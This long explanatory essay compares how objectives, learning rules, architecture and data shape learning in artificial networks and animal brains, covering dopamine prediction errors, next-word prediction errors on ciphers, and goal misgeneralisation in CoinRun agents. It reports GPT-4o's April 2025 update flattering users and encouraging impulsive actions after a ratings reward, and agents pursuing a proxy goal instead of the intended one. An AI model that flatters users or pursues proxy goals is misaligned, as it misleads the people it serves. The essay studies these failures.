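# How objectives and plasticity shape what artificial neural networks learn, compared with animal brains

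## Objectives, learning rules and plasticity in brains and networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Animal brains also learn largely by changing connections, the synapses between nerve cells, and the first artificial networks were loosely based on the brain. Engineers choose a quantity, the objective, and train the network to lower it (a loss) or raise it (a reward), usually in one long phase after which the connection strengths stay fixed. Brains, by contrast, evolved through natural selection for survival and reproduction, and they keep changing throughout the animal's life. Neuroscientists call this capacity to change with new experience plasticity, and the term is also used for artificial networks.

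A system's objective, its learning rule (the procedure that changes its connections in response to experience), its wiring and its experience could each explain what it learns. Which of them explains the most is an open question that experiments can address.

### How a network learns

*Deep learning for computational biology* describes the usual artificial neural network, in which units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the output of every unit in the previous layer by a number, called the weight of that connection, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The most popular function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Learning means changing the weights, which are comparable to synaptic strengths in a brain.

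Two weights are enough to see how. Take a toy network with two inputs and one output, where the output is the first input times the first weight plus the second input times the second weight. Suppose the input (1, 0) ought to give the output 2, and let the loss be the square of the difference between output and target. With both weights at zero the output is 0 and the loss is 4. The gradient is the slope of the loss for each weight, that is, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight against its slope:

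new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Here the slope is −4 for the first weight and zero for the second, because the second input was off. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight goes from 0 to 0.4 and the loss drops to 2.56. One more step takes the weight to 0.72 and the loss to about 1.64. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the first weight settles at 2.

When given the input (0, 1), which was not in its training, the network outputs 0 because training never changed the second weight from 0. Weights of 2 and 50 would fit the training example equally well but output 50 for this new input, so the loss alone does not determine the answer. Generalisation is how a system behaves on inputs outside its training, and inductive bias is whatever makes a learner settle on one of the many solutions that fit its experience. In the toy network, the bias comes from the starting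 weights together with the learning rule.

A network can lower its loss without computing gradients. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, describe a cruder method, sometimes known as "twiddling", that changes one weight slightly, keeps the change if the loss fell or reverses it if not, and then moves on to the next weight. This works, but slowly. Changing all the weights at once learns at about the same rate per pass through the network, because the effects of the other weights obscure the effect of each one. Backpropagation, the standard method, works back from the output through the layers to compute how much each weight contributed to the error. All three methods can lower the same loss, so the objective does not determine the learning rule.

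It also leaves open where the error comes from. In supervised learning, someone supplies the right answer for every example, such as "dog" for a picture of a dog, and the network gets an error for each of its output units. In self-supervised learning, the right answer comes from the data, as when a program hides the next word of a sentence and the network predicts it. Marblestone and colleagues give versions that a brain could use, such as predicting sound from sight, or the right half of a scene from the left. The mathematics can be the same as in supervised learning, but nobody has to label the examples, so the supply is enormous.

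In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives only a single number for how well it did, with no indication of which output should have been different. It has to find that out by trial and error, which is why Marblestone and colleagues call reinforcement learning generally much less efficient than supervised learning. However, it can learn without being given the right answers, as long as there is a way to score results.

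### How a synapse changes

Brains have several forms of plasticity, and the best-established kind involves no error at all. In Hebbian plasticity, which takes its name from the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse changes according to the correlation between the activity of the cell that sends and the activity of the cell that receives. The simplest version is a product:

change in strength = step size × sender's activity × receiver's activity

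Each synapse needs only local information to change its strength. In some neurons, the order of spikes also matters, and a difference of milliseconds between spikes in the two connected cells determines whether the synapse strengthens or weakens. Certain Hebbian rules find the directions along which the inputs vary most. In doing so, as Marblestone and colleagues point out, they minimise the error of reconstructing the input, so a circuit can lower a loss without any part of it calculating that loss.

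Neuromodulators such as dopamine, serotonin and acetylcholine alter how whole circuits respond, and they can switch plasticity on and off in particular areas at particular times. The simplest model multiplies the Hebbian product by a third factor, the level of the modulator. The same pairing of activity then causes a lasting change in the synapse if a reward signal arrives, and little or none otherwise.

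The reward signal that neuroscientists know best is the reward prediction error, the difference between the value an animal expected and the value it got. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea back to conditioning experiments, particularly one by Leon Kamin in the 1960s. Kamin trained rats on a cue until they fully expected the outcome that followed, then presented a new cue together with the old one. The rats failed to learn about the new cue, although the outcome followed it too. Closeness in time alone therefore does not drive learning; the outcome has to be surprising.

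Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned this into an algorithm for computers in the 1980s, temporal difference learning. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* gives the error in its usual form:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

The temporal-difference error is the current reward plus the discounted value of the next moment, minus the value of the current moment. The value V is the learner's estimate of future reward, and the discount factor γ, between zero and one, gives less weight to later rewards.

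Suppose a monkey gets a drop of juice, worth 1, just after a light comes on, and let γ be 0.9. At first every value is zero, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Each error raises the value of the light until it reaches 1. From then on, the error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The error now occurs when the light appears unexpectedly, and is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

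Dopamine cells in the midbrain of monkeys behave much like this. According to *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* (Niv, Duff and Dayan, 2005), the cells respond to an unexpected reward, shift their response to the earliest cue as training goes on, and fall below their resting rate when an expected reward does not come. In the founding 1997 paper by Schultz, Dayan and Montague, between 55 and 80% of the recorded dopamine cells showed this pattern. There is also causal evidence. Dudhabhate and Costa report that when Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine cells in rats during a blocking experiment like Kamin's, the rats learned about the cue that would normally be blocked.

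Dopamine cell firing does not exactly match the temporal difference error, δ. These cells fire only two to four times a second at rest, so their firing rate can rise much more than it can fall. Niv and colleagues cite rises of about 270% for positive errors and falls of about 55% for negative ones. The theory can accommodate this asymmetry as a feature of how the cells encode the error. It is harder to reconcile the theory with findings that dopamine supports learning when no reward is present, and that some dopamine cells respond when one reward replaces another of similar size. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the temporal difference account significantly or to drop it. It seems safe to say that many dopamine cells carry a signal very like δ in many tasks, but doubtful that dopamine as a whole is a reward prediction error.

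### Why fitness is not the brain's loss

Animals change on two timescales. Experience changes synapses within a life, while selection changes which gene variants are common over generations, and so changes the brains that animals start out with. Treating fitness, an organism's success in leaving descendants, as the brain's loss function conflates these two processes.

Fitness cannot serve as the brain's loss function, because nothing in the brain computes it or signals it to synapses. A training program calculates the loss from the current examples each time it changes the weights, and it can find the slope of the loss for every weight. An animal's fitness takes a lifetime or longer to determine and has meaning only relative to other members of the population. Selection also does not adjust individual synapses, and animals do not genetically pass on the synaptic strengths they acquired by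 learning.

Genes can, however, build a brain that computes stand-ins, and selection will favour stand-ins that tended to accompany survival and reproduction. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that specifying an error signal from which an animal quickly learns a solution may take far fewer biological resources than specifying the solution itself. A duckling imprints on a template of its parent and can then use the template to set goals for learning other skills, such as foraging. They also describe a hypothetical brain area that first learns to detect faces by a crude test, two dots above a line. Further training then teaches it to tell facial expressions apart, using representations from unsupervised learning and error signals from other brain areas that process social rewards.

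Pursuing a stand-in for a goal does not always serve the goal. For example, an animal that learns to seek sweetness raises or lowers some internal quantity, but whether this helps it leave descendants depends on what is sweet in its surroundings.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

A brain that keeps learning for decades has to take in new things without losing what it already knows. A network with fixed weights avoids this problem, but engineers face it in continual learning, where they train one network on a stream of changing tasks or data without starting afresh.

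Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on something new. The toy network from above shows this. After training, its weights are 2 and 0, and it correctly answers 2 to the input (1, 0). Suppose it then trains on a second task, where the input (1, 1) should give −2. Both inputs are on, so both weights get the same gradient and fall by the same amount, to 0 and −2. The network now gets the second task right, but the input (1, 0) gives 0, as it did before any training, and the loss on the first task is back at 4. Weights of 2 and −4 would have satisfied both tasks, but gradient descent didn't reach them because it used only the loss on the current example.

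Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. The toy network completely forgets earlier tasks, but it does not lose plasticity. On the second task, it removes two fifths of the remaining error at every step, regardless of its starting weights or how many tasks came before.

Researchers test for forgetting and loss of plasticity in different ways. To measure forgetting, they train a network on a new task and then retest it on the old one. To measure loss of plasticity, they train a previously trained network and a fresh one on the same new task and compare how well they learn it. A remedy for one problem need not help with the other. Freezing all the weights, for example, prevents forgetting but also stops the network from learning anything new.

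### Karpathy's claim

In *The space of minds*, a short blog post from November 2025, the AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy compares brains with large language models (networks trained on huge amounts of text). He grants that they differ in their material, their learning algorithms and how they run. An animal is a body that learns continuously, whereas a language model, in his description, starts up from fixed weights with knowledge that ends at a cutoff date. But he ranks the difference in optimisation pressure, or objective, above these "because it dictates asymptotics". He seems to mean that the objective determines where a learner ends up, while the material and algorithm affect how it gets there.

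For animals, he lists an embodied self that has to keep itself alive in a dangerous physical world. He also lists natural selection, which he says produced drives for power, status, dominance and reproduction, along with ready-made responses such as fear, anger and disgust. His other two items are social life, which uses much of the brain's capacity for modelling other minds, forming bonds and telling friend from foe, and the need to balance exploring against exploiting, which leads to curiosity and play.

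For language models the largest source of training signal is the imitation of human text, which in his view makes them able to mimic any region of their training data. Reinforcement learning on sets of problems comes on top, and favours models that guess what the task behind a prompt is and collect the reward for it. Then companies run trials on users, comparing versions by how many people come back each day, and this selects for flattery. He also expects language models to be more uneven than animals. An animal lives among many tasks and many adversaries, and failing at any of them means death, whereas a model that cannot count the letters in a word suffers nothing comparable. (As biology this is too strong, since most animals survive most of their failures.)

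The post is an argument and contains no experiment. Parts of it are plausible, and the point about user trials even includes a mechanism, but the argument is hard to test as it stands for two reasons. First, its lists mix timescales. Selection among animals works over generations, while a network learns to imitate text within its own training. The trials on users, in which companies keep some versions of a model and drop others, are closer to selection. Second, "imitation of human text" combines a loss and a body of data. A network trained on birdsong with the same next-item loss would turn out very different, and that difference could not be attributed to the objective.

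An objective determines where a learner ends up in the long run only if one solution fits best and the learner can reach it. The two-weight network reached zero loss on its first task, but infinitely many other solutions would have done the same, and its starting weights and learning rule determined which one it reached.

### Four ingredients and a fair comparison

Marblestone and colleagues had described brains in much the same terms nine years earlier. They hypothesised that the brain optimises cost functions (their term for losses), that these functions differ between brain areas and change over development, and that the optimisation takes place within an architecture already structured for the problems the animal has to solve. If they are right, the animals in Karpathy's comparison learn from many objectives within a lifetime, which their brains generate internally on a schedule set by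 evolution.

Marblestone and colleagues' claim that the brain optimises cost functions is testable, although they concede that one can write down a cost function for arbitrary dynamics after the fact. They say the brain contains machinery that produces specific error signals and delivers them to specific circuits, and anatomists can look for such machinery. The claim also predicts that an optimising circuit will return to its optimum after an experimenter disturbs it, and that its synapses will change mostly along the gradient. When they wrote, nobody could monitor enough synapses at once to check the second prediction.

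The designer of an artificial network specifies an objective, a learning rule and an architecture, and training determines the rest. Systems neuroscientists have suggested that we might understand a brain circuit by identifying the same three things, instead of cataloguing what each neuron responds to. The data matter too, and *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on altered states of consciousness, treats all four as design dimensions that researchers can vary systematically and test against recordings and behaviour. It also cites a large comparison of models in which very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations (the patterns of activity by which it encodes what it sees) about equally well. A good match with the brain is therefore weak evidence for any particular objective.

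A fair comparison varies one ingredient and holds the other three fixed. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) trains a network in stages, each of which adjusts to its own loss, with no error passing back from later stages. To test whether this isolation matters, the paper also trains a second network with the same loss and architecture but lets errors pass back between stages, so that only the route by which errors reach the weights changes. The other models it uses for comparison also match its network in architecture and training images.

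Comparisons between trained networks and brains need an untrained network as a control, which is easy to leave out. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared four learning rules by how closely the resulting networks matched human brain scans. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, an untrained network with the same architecture matched the scans better than the one trained with backpropagation when the networks were shown images 224 pixels wide. Scoring only trained networks would have credited learning with a resemblance that came from the architecture. However, training had used images 32 pixels wide, and at that size the untrained network's lead vanished. The researchers conclude that the mismatch in resolution produced the lead, and that training had not damaged the early layers.

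Comparisons with living animals are harder to control. An experimenter can fix the data by controlling what a chick sees from the day it hatches, but cannot make the chick learn by backpropagation. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) also warn that people tend to take human perception as the reference point and misread what a machine is doing, and that they confuse a mechanism that is sufficient for a task with one that is necessary. Earlier work had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks need feedback connections, but Funke and colleagues found that they might not. A network that does such a task without feedback shows that the task can be done that way, but only measurements on brains can show whether brains do it that way too.

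## Next-word prediction and the errors it leaves in language models

Language models provide the best support for Karpathy's view that the objective determines what a system learns. Their main objective, predicting the next word, can be written in one line. In 2023, a group of cognitive scientists used it to predict which mistakes the models of the time would make on tasks that seem to have little to do with next-word prediction. The predictions were largely correct, though it is less clear how much the objective was responsible for the mistakes.

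### The next-token loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in a passage, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when the model assigns the actual token a probability of 1, 0.69 when it assigns 0.5, and 4.61 when it assigns 0.01. Each training step adjusts the weights to raise the actual token's probability. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the combined probability of the other tokens falls.

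Suppose that after the words "I wrote a", the training text continues with "letter" 80% of the time and "book" 20% of the time. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 0.50. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the average loss is 0.69. With 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.93, because the loss is so high whenever "book" appears. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text.

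As a model lowers its next-token loss over a large body of text, it also learns how common whole passages are. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the next-token losses add up to minus the log probability of the passage. Most passages occur once or never, so the network has to estimate their probability from patterns they share with other passages.

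*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that a language model learns a whole distribution of continuations, including rare ones, so it isn't an "average of the internet", and that bland output usually comes from how companies sample from the model and train it further.

### From the loss to a prediction about errors

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses a method from cognitive science, where researchers try to understand an intelligent system through the problems it developed to solve. (Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the items before it.) One of the paper's examples is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds and finds them again months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on stored seeds. Knowing what problem an animal had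 to solve helps to predict what it will be good at. A language model's problem is to predict the next word of internet text.

The argument then uses Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given an input is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The likelihood measures how well the input fits that answer, and the prior is how common the answer is as a piece of text. When decoding a cipher, only one answer is right, and a perfect decoder would give it a likelihood of 1 and every other answer 0, so the prior would make no difference. But a network's estimates are imperfect, and some wrong answers keep a likelihood above zero, so the prior can affect the output.

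Take a coded message whose correct decoding is an odd sentence, and suppose a much more ordinary sentence would almost fit. Let the odd sentence have a likelihood of 0.9 and a prior of 0.02, and the ordinary one a likelihood of 0.1 and a prior of 0.98. The probability of the correct answer is then

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.16

The code favours the correct sentence nine to one, but the model would still usually get it wrong because that sentence has a low prior. If the two sentences were equally common, the correct one would get a probability of 0.9. Better decoding also helps, since with likelihoods of 0.999 and 0.001 the correct sentence gets about 0.95 despite its low prior. The prior matters more when the model is less sure of the decoding. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's errors should look as if it calculated likelihoods and priors,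 not that it does so internally.

They predicted that accuracy would fall when the right answer was a rare sequence of words. They also expected it to fall when the task was rare in the training text, since the model would have had few examples for estimating the likelihood. They expected rare inputs to matter less, because networks often cope well with new inputs to a familiar task.

### Ciphers and other exact tasks

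The best-known test used rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and that people use to hide spoilers on internet forums. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site and made less probable versions by replacing some words with unlikely but grammatical ones. In one example, a question about building a bridge became one about dogs climbing a jungle. They then shuffled the words of those versions to make the least probable set. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when its words were shuffled.

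Many of the wrong answers were also the kind the Bayesian argument predicts. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) changed a single word in each of a set of sentences to make it improbable, then encoded the sentences. In one, names were "chanted" for security reasons, and GPT-4 decoded the word as "changed". Both GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 gave the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

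Rare tasks were harder too. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages encoded with a shift of 1, the usual textbook example, and 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A person who could decode the other two would have little trouble with this one. With rare shifts, the model often produced a famous quotation, such as the opening of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech. When a model can get almost nothing from the code, its output depends mainly on the prior probability of the text, which is high for famous quotations.

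Alphabetical order is, by one estimate, about 150 times as common in web text as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order and 32% into reverse alphabetical order. Number lists served as a control, because ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often. GPT-4 sorted 82% of them correctly into ascending order and 80% into descending order.

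The 2024 version of the study tested five models, and rarer answers significantly lowered accuracy in all but two combinations of model and task. As predicted, rarer inputs had little effect on accuracy, except when the models had to give a public figure's birthday, which can't be worked out from the person's name. All five models are now long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current models.

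### Data, tokeniser or size

The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, probably does not fully explain these errors. Models receive tokens rather than letters, which could put them at a disadvantage with ciphers, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both spelled more than 99% of 1,000 single-token words correctly. Tasks that involve only whole words are better evidence. When GPT-4 had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, its accuracy fell from 83% for ordinary sentences to 2% for improbable ones.

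More recent results on counting letters also suggest that the tokeniser is an obstacle models can overcome. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 counted correctly in 76.8% of trials with step-by-step reasoning off and in 100% with it on, using the same tokeniser in both settings. Of its 116 errors, 100 were on a single one of the five test items. Two Claude models made no errors in either setting.

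Model size doesn't explain the pattern well either. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on almost every task, but its accuracy still varied with how common the task and the answer were. Two models are too few to show that the effect would persist however large the models became.

The effects of the training data are much harder to separate from those of the objective. Trained with the same loss on text full of shift-2 ciphers, GPT-4 would presumably have been good at shift 2. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might produce the same errors, because any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how common a sentence is, and any statistical learner to how common a task is.

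McCoy and colleagues showed that someone who knows the objective and roughly what is in the data can predict a model's errors without looking inside it. This is good evidence that the objective and the data together shape what a model learns. It does not show that the objective matters more than the data, because none of these studies trained networks of the same design on the same text with different losses.

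### Adding a reward for correct reasoning

If next-word prediction causes these errors, training on a different objective might remove them. OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, gave researchers an early chance to test this. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to solve problems by writing a chain of thought, a series of steps that come before the answer.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their tests on o1. Its accuracy on ciphers still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. o1 did much better than GPT-4 on rare tasks. GPT-4 had correctly formed a word from the first letters of the words in a list 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time, whereas o1 scored 100% and 99.9%, but o1 used far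 more reasoning tokens for the second-letter version. A gap in accuracy also reappeared when the researchers made sorting harder by choosing only words that began with "i".

It's unclear how much of this improvement came from the new objective, since o1 differs from GPT-4 in ways OpenAI has not published. GPT-4 got considerably better at ciphers without further training when the prompt told it to work step by step, though common answers and tasks remained easier. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) found that models reasoning this way remain sensitive to probability. The model generates the written steps as text too, so they are subject to the same problem.

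Later reasoning models show a similar mixture. On the decryption problems in *CipherBank* (2025), DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 25.91 overall, against 9.86 for its ordinary chat model V3, but R1's scores on individual ciphers ranged from 0.38 to 73.28. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a case in which R1 decoded a message correctly, but its written reasoning repeatedly expressed doubt about the result because it "does not make sense in English". This is only one example, but it is a clear sign of a prior that favors ordinary English.

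Reinforcement learning might leave a prior in place because it can only strengthen answers that the model produces. If a model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.16, as in the example above, 16 attempts will include at least one success about 94% of the time. With a probability of 0.001, the chance is under 2%, so there is usually nothing to reward.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a threshold of this sort in a small artificial world. When the researchers could expect enough groups of attempts to contain a success with a new action, training made the agent adopt the action and use it under other rules too. When they could expect fewer, the agent kept its habit from pretraining (the initial phase of training). *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped most when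 pretraining had included some hard problems, but not many, improving results on still harder problems by more than 22 percentage points.

Pretraining can also hinder later training. In the toy image experiments of *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), reinforcement learning reduced the share of test images that a pretrained network could get right within several tries, but not for a network that started from random weights. More skewed data also delayed improvement on the hard classes. The effect of a second objective therefore depends partly on the first objective and its data.

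Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tracked such biases through the training stages of Olmo-3-7B, whose developers released a copy of the model from each stage. They asked the model for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, and counted how often it repeated the same answer. They called a preference deep if it persisted when they put the question in other everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and shallow if it did not. After pretraining, the model had deep preferences on 9.8% of the questions and shallow ones on 8.0%. By the end of reinforcement learning, the deep share had risen to 12.6% and the shallow share to 38.9%.

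These preferences are not errors, since any butterfly would be an acceptable answer. But comparing the training stages helps to separate the effect of the data from that of the objective. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining, normally keeps the next-token loss and changes only the training text, to examples of good answers. That stage alone raised the shallow share from 8.0% to 25.0%, so more than half of the total increase came without a new kind of objective.

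Models from 2026 still make mistakes similar to those of older models. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to get there too. On 500 everyday questions with a tempting wrong answer, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to associations that are frequent in the training text, such as short distances with walking. However, their proof assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidate answers, so the outcome depends on frequency.

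Experiments on models' internal activity give this explanation only weak support. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and removed the part of its internal activity associated with word frequency. This recovered the right answer in only 1.7 to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5 to 2.1% for a random change of the same size. In another family of models, it did no better than the random change. The removed activity may carry information besides frequency, but many present-day errors probably have other causes. Because the tests from 2025 and 2026 use different tasks, they do not show how far the original gap of 51% to 13% has closed.

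### Ratings as a reward

A second objective can introduce errors of its own. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

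Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings get a tenth of the weight in the total reward, the frank reply totals 0.94 and the flattering reply 0.72. If they get half the weight, the frank reply totals 0.70 and the flattering reply 0.80. Training then makes flattery more common, even though each reply's scores on the two signals are unchanged.

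OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

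User approval thus affected the model twice, as a reward during training and as a reason to keep this version. The second is the kind of selection Karpathy meant when he wrote about trials on users. The episode also fits his broader claim, since OpenAI got noticeably different behaviour from the same line of models within weeks by changing what it rewarded. But the update also changed the data and how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and its staff are best placed to know, but they describe it as an early assessment.

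### People who predict words

Brain recordings by Goldstein and colleagues (2022) indicate that people also predict upcoming words. However, neighbouring words in speech are related, so brain activity that still reflects the last few words can look like a prediction of the next one.

If prediction were enough to cause the errors in the cipher tests, people should make them too. McCoy and colleagues note that people do show some of the same tendencies, since they find probable sentences easier to process and, in at least some cases, do better on a practised task than on a similar new one. But people also use language to ask for things, make plans and work out what someone else wants, and predicting the next word is useful to them mainly as a means to these ends. McCoy and colleagues suspect that this variety of tasks makes people less sensitive to probability than language models are.

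They also expect people to be better at applying one procedure to any version of a task, because people can reason explicitly and hold intermediate steps in working memory. For example, someone who can count three letters back can also count two. This second explanation has less to do with objectives. It fits o1's results on acronyms well, since o1 wrote out its reasoning and no longer did much worse on the rare version.

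McCoy and colleagues did not give people the same tests, so both explanations remain guesses. Researchers could ask people to decode the "chanted" sentence and others like it, either quickly in their heads or with pencil and paper so they could write down each letter. If people wrote "changed" about as often as GPT-4 did when working in their heads, but rarely when working on paper, the difference between people and the older models would lie more in how they work out an answer than in what they learned language for.

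## How agents trained on the same reward come to behave differently

McCoy and colleagues could predict many of a language model's errors from its objective and its training data. In reinforcement learning, the objective can be less useful for predicting behavior. An agent may earn nearly all the available reward in training and still pursue something else when its surroundings change.

As with the two-weight network, many settings of the weights can perform equally well in training but produce different behavior elsewhere, a problem called underdetermination. Reward can favor one setting over another only if they lead to different amounts of reward in training. Otherwise, which setting the agent learns depends on inductive bias, starting weights and data.

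Take a toy agent in a video game that heads for whichever place it values most:

value = w₁ × coin signal + w₂ × end signal

In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. Suppose the coin produces a signal of 1 and the end wall, which is much bigger on the screen, produces a signal of 3. If the agent gives these signals weights w₁ and w₂, it values the end of the level correctly whenever w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. Weights of 1 and 0 satisfy this equation, as do weights of 0 and 1/3, but the first pair produces an agent that goes to the coin and the second produces one that goes to the end of the level whatever is there.

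Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the signal it multiplies. The signal for the end of the level is three times as strong as the coin's, so if both weights start at zero, w₂ (the end) grows three times as fast as w₁ (the coin), and they settle at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. If someone then moves the coin, the agent values the coin's new place at 0.1 and the end of the level at 0.9, so it runs to the end. An agent that had started with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 would have had no error to correct, and would still follow coins.

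### CoinRun

The real version of this game is CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left of a computer-generated level and must get past obstacles that kill it on contact to reach a single coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. Agents trained on enough levels learned to play new ones almost perfectly.

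In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels of the game with the coin at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In training, running to the end of the level always meant getting the coin, so it could stand in for that goal, much as evolved drives stand in for fitness.

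An agent that runs right will pick up some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 points may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, so their rates are not directly comparable.)

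"Running to the end" could mean several things, and Langosco and colleagues found two of them in a single agent. The agent has an actor, which chooses its moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Training on the same reward had led the critic to assign high value to the end wall and the actor to move right. The critic gave high estimates near the wall, and across 950 images, a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through and kept going right all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

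In another of their experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered them a yellow gem and a red line, the agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward had never favoured colour over shape, so this preference must have come from the network, the learning rule or the images.

### How many moved coins it takes

A richer objective or more varied training data might rule out the unwanted goals, and the CoinRun results support the part about data. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in just 2% of training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably, and raising that share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

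All these experiments used the same reward, which depended only on the coin and did not need correcting. The original training lacked levels in which going for the coin and going to the end earned different rewards.

However, 2% is not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that a wrong goal can survive training if the levels that expose it are rare enough. For example, if rewards range from 0 to 1, an agent that always runs to the end might score perfectly except in the 2% of levels with a moved coin. Even if it earns nothing in those levels, it averages 0.98. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.05 of the best possible score, it can produce this agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on the learner's inductive bias,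 which the proof leaves out.

In one set of experiments, agents controlled a mouse in a maze. For standard training to work, about 10% of the training levels had to distinguish the right goal from the wrong one in two of the tasks, and about 1% in the third. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found a case where agents kept pursuing the wrong goal more persistently than in CoinRun. They trained agents with cheese in one corner of a maze and gradually widened the region where it could appear, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

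Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried changing the objective. Standard training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. They instead tried to minimise the worst regret, where

regret = best achievable reward on a level − reward the agent earned

An agent that ignores a moved coin has high regret on that level, however rare such levels are. The training program searches for high-regret levels and repeats them, so the agent sees them far more often than it would by chance. In the task with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1% of the original levels distinguished between the goals.

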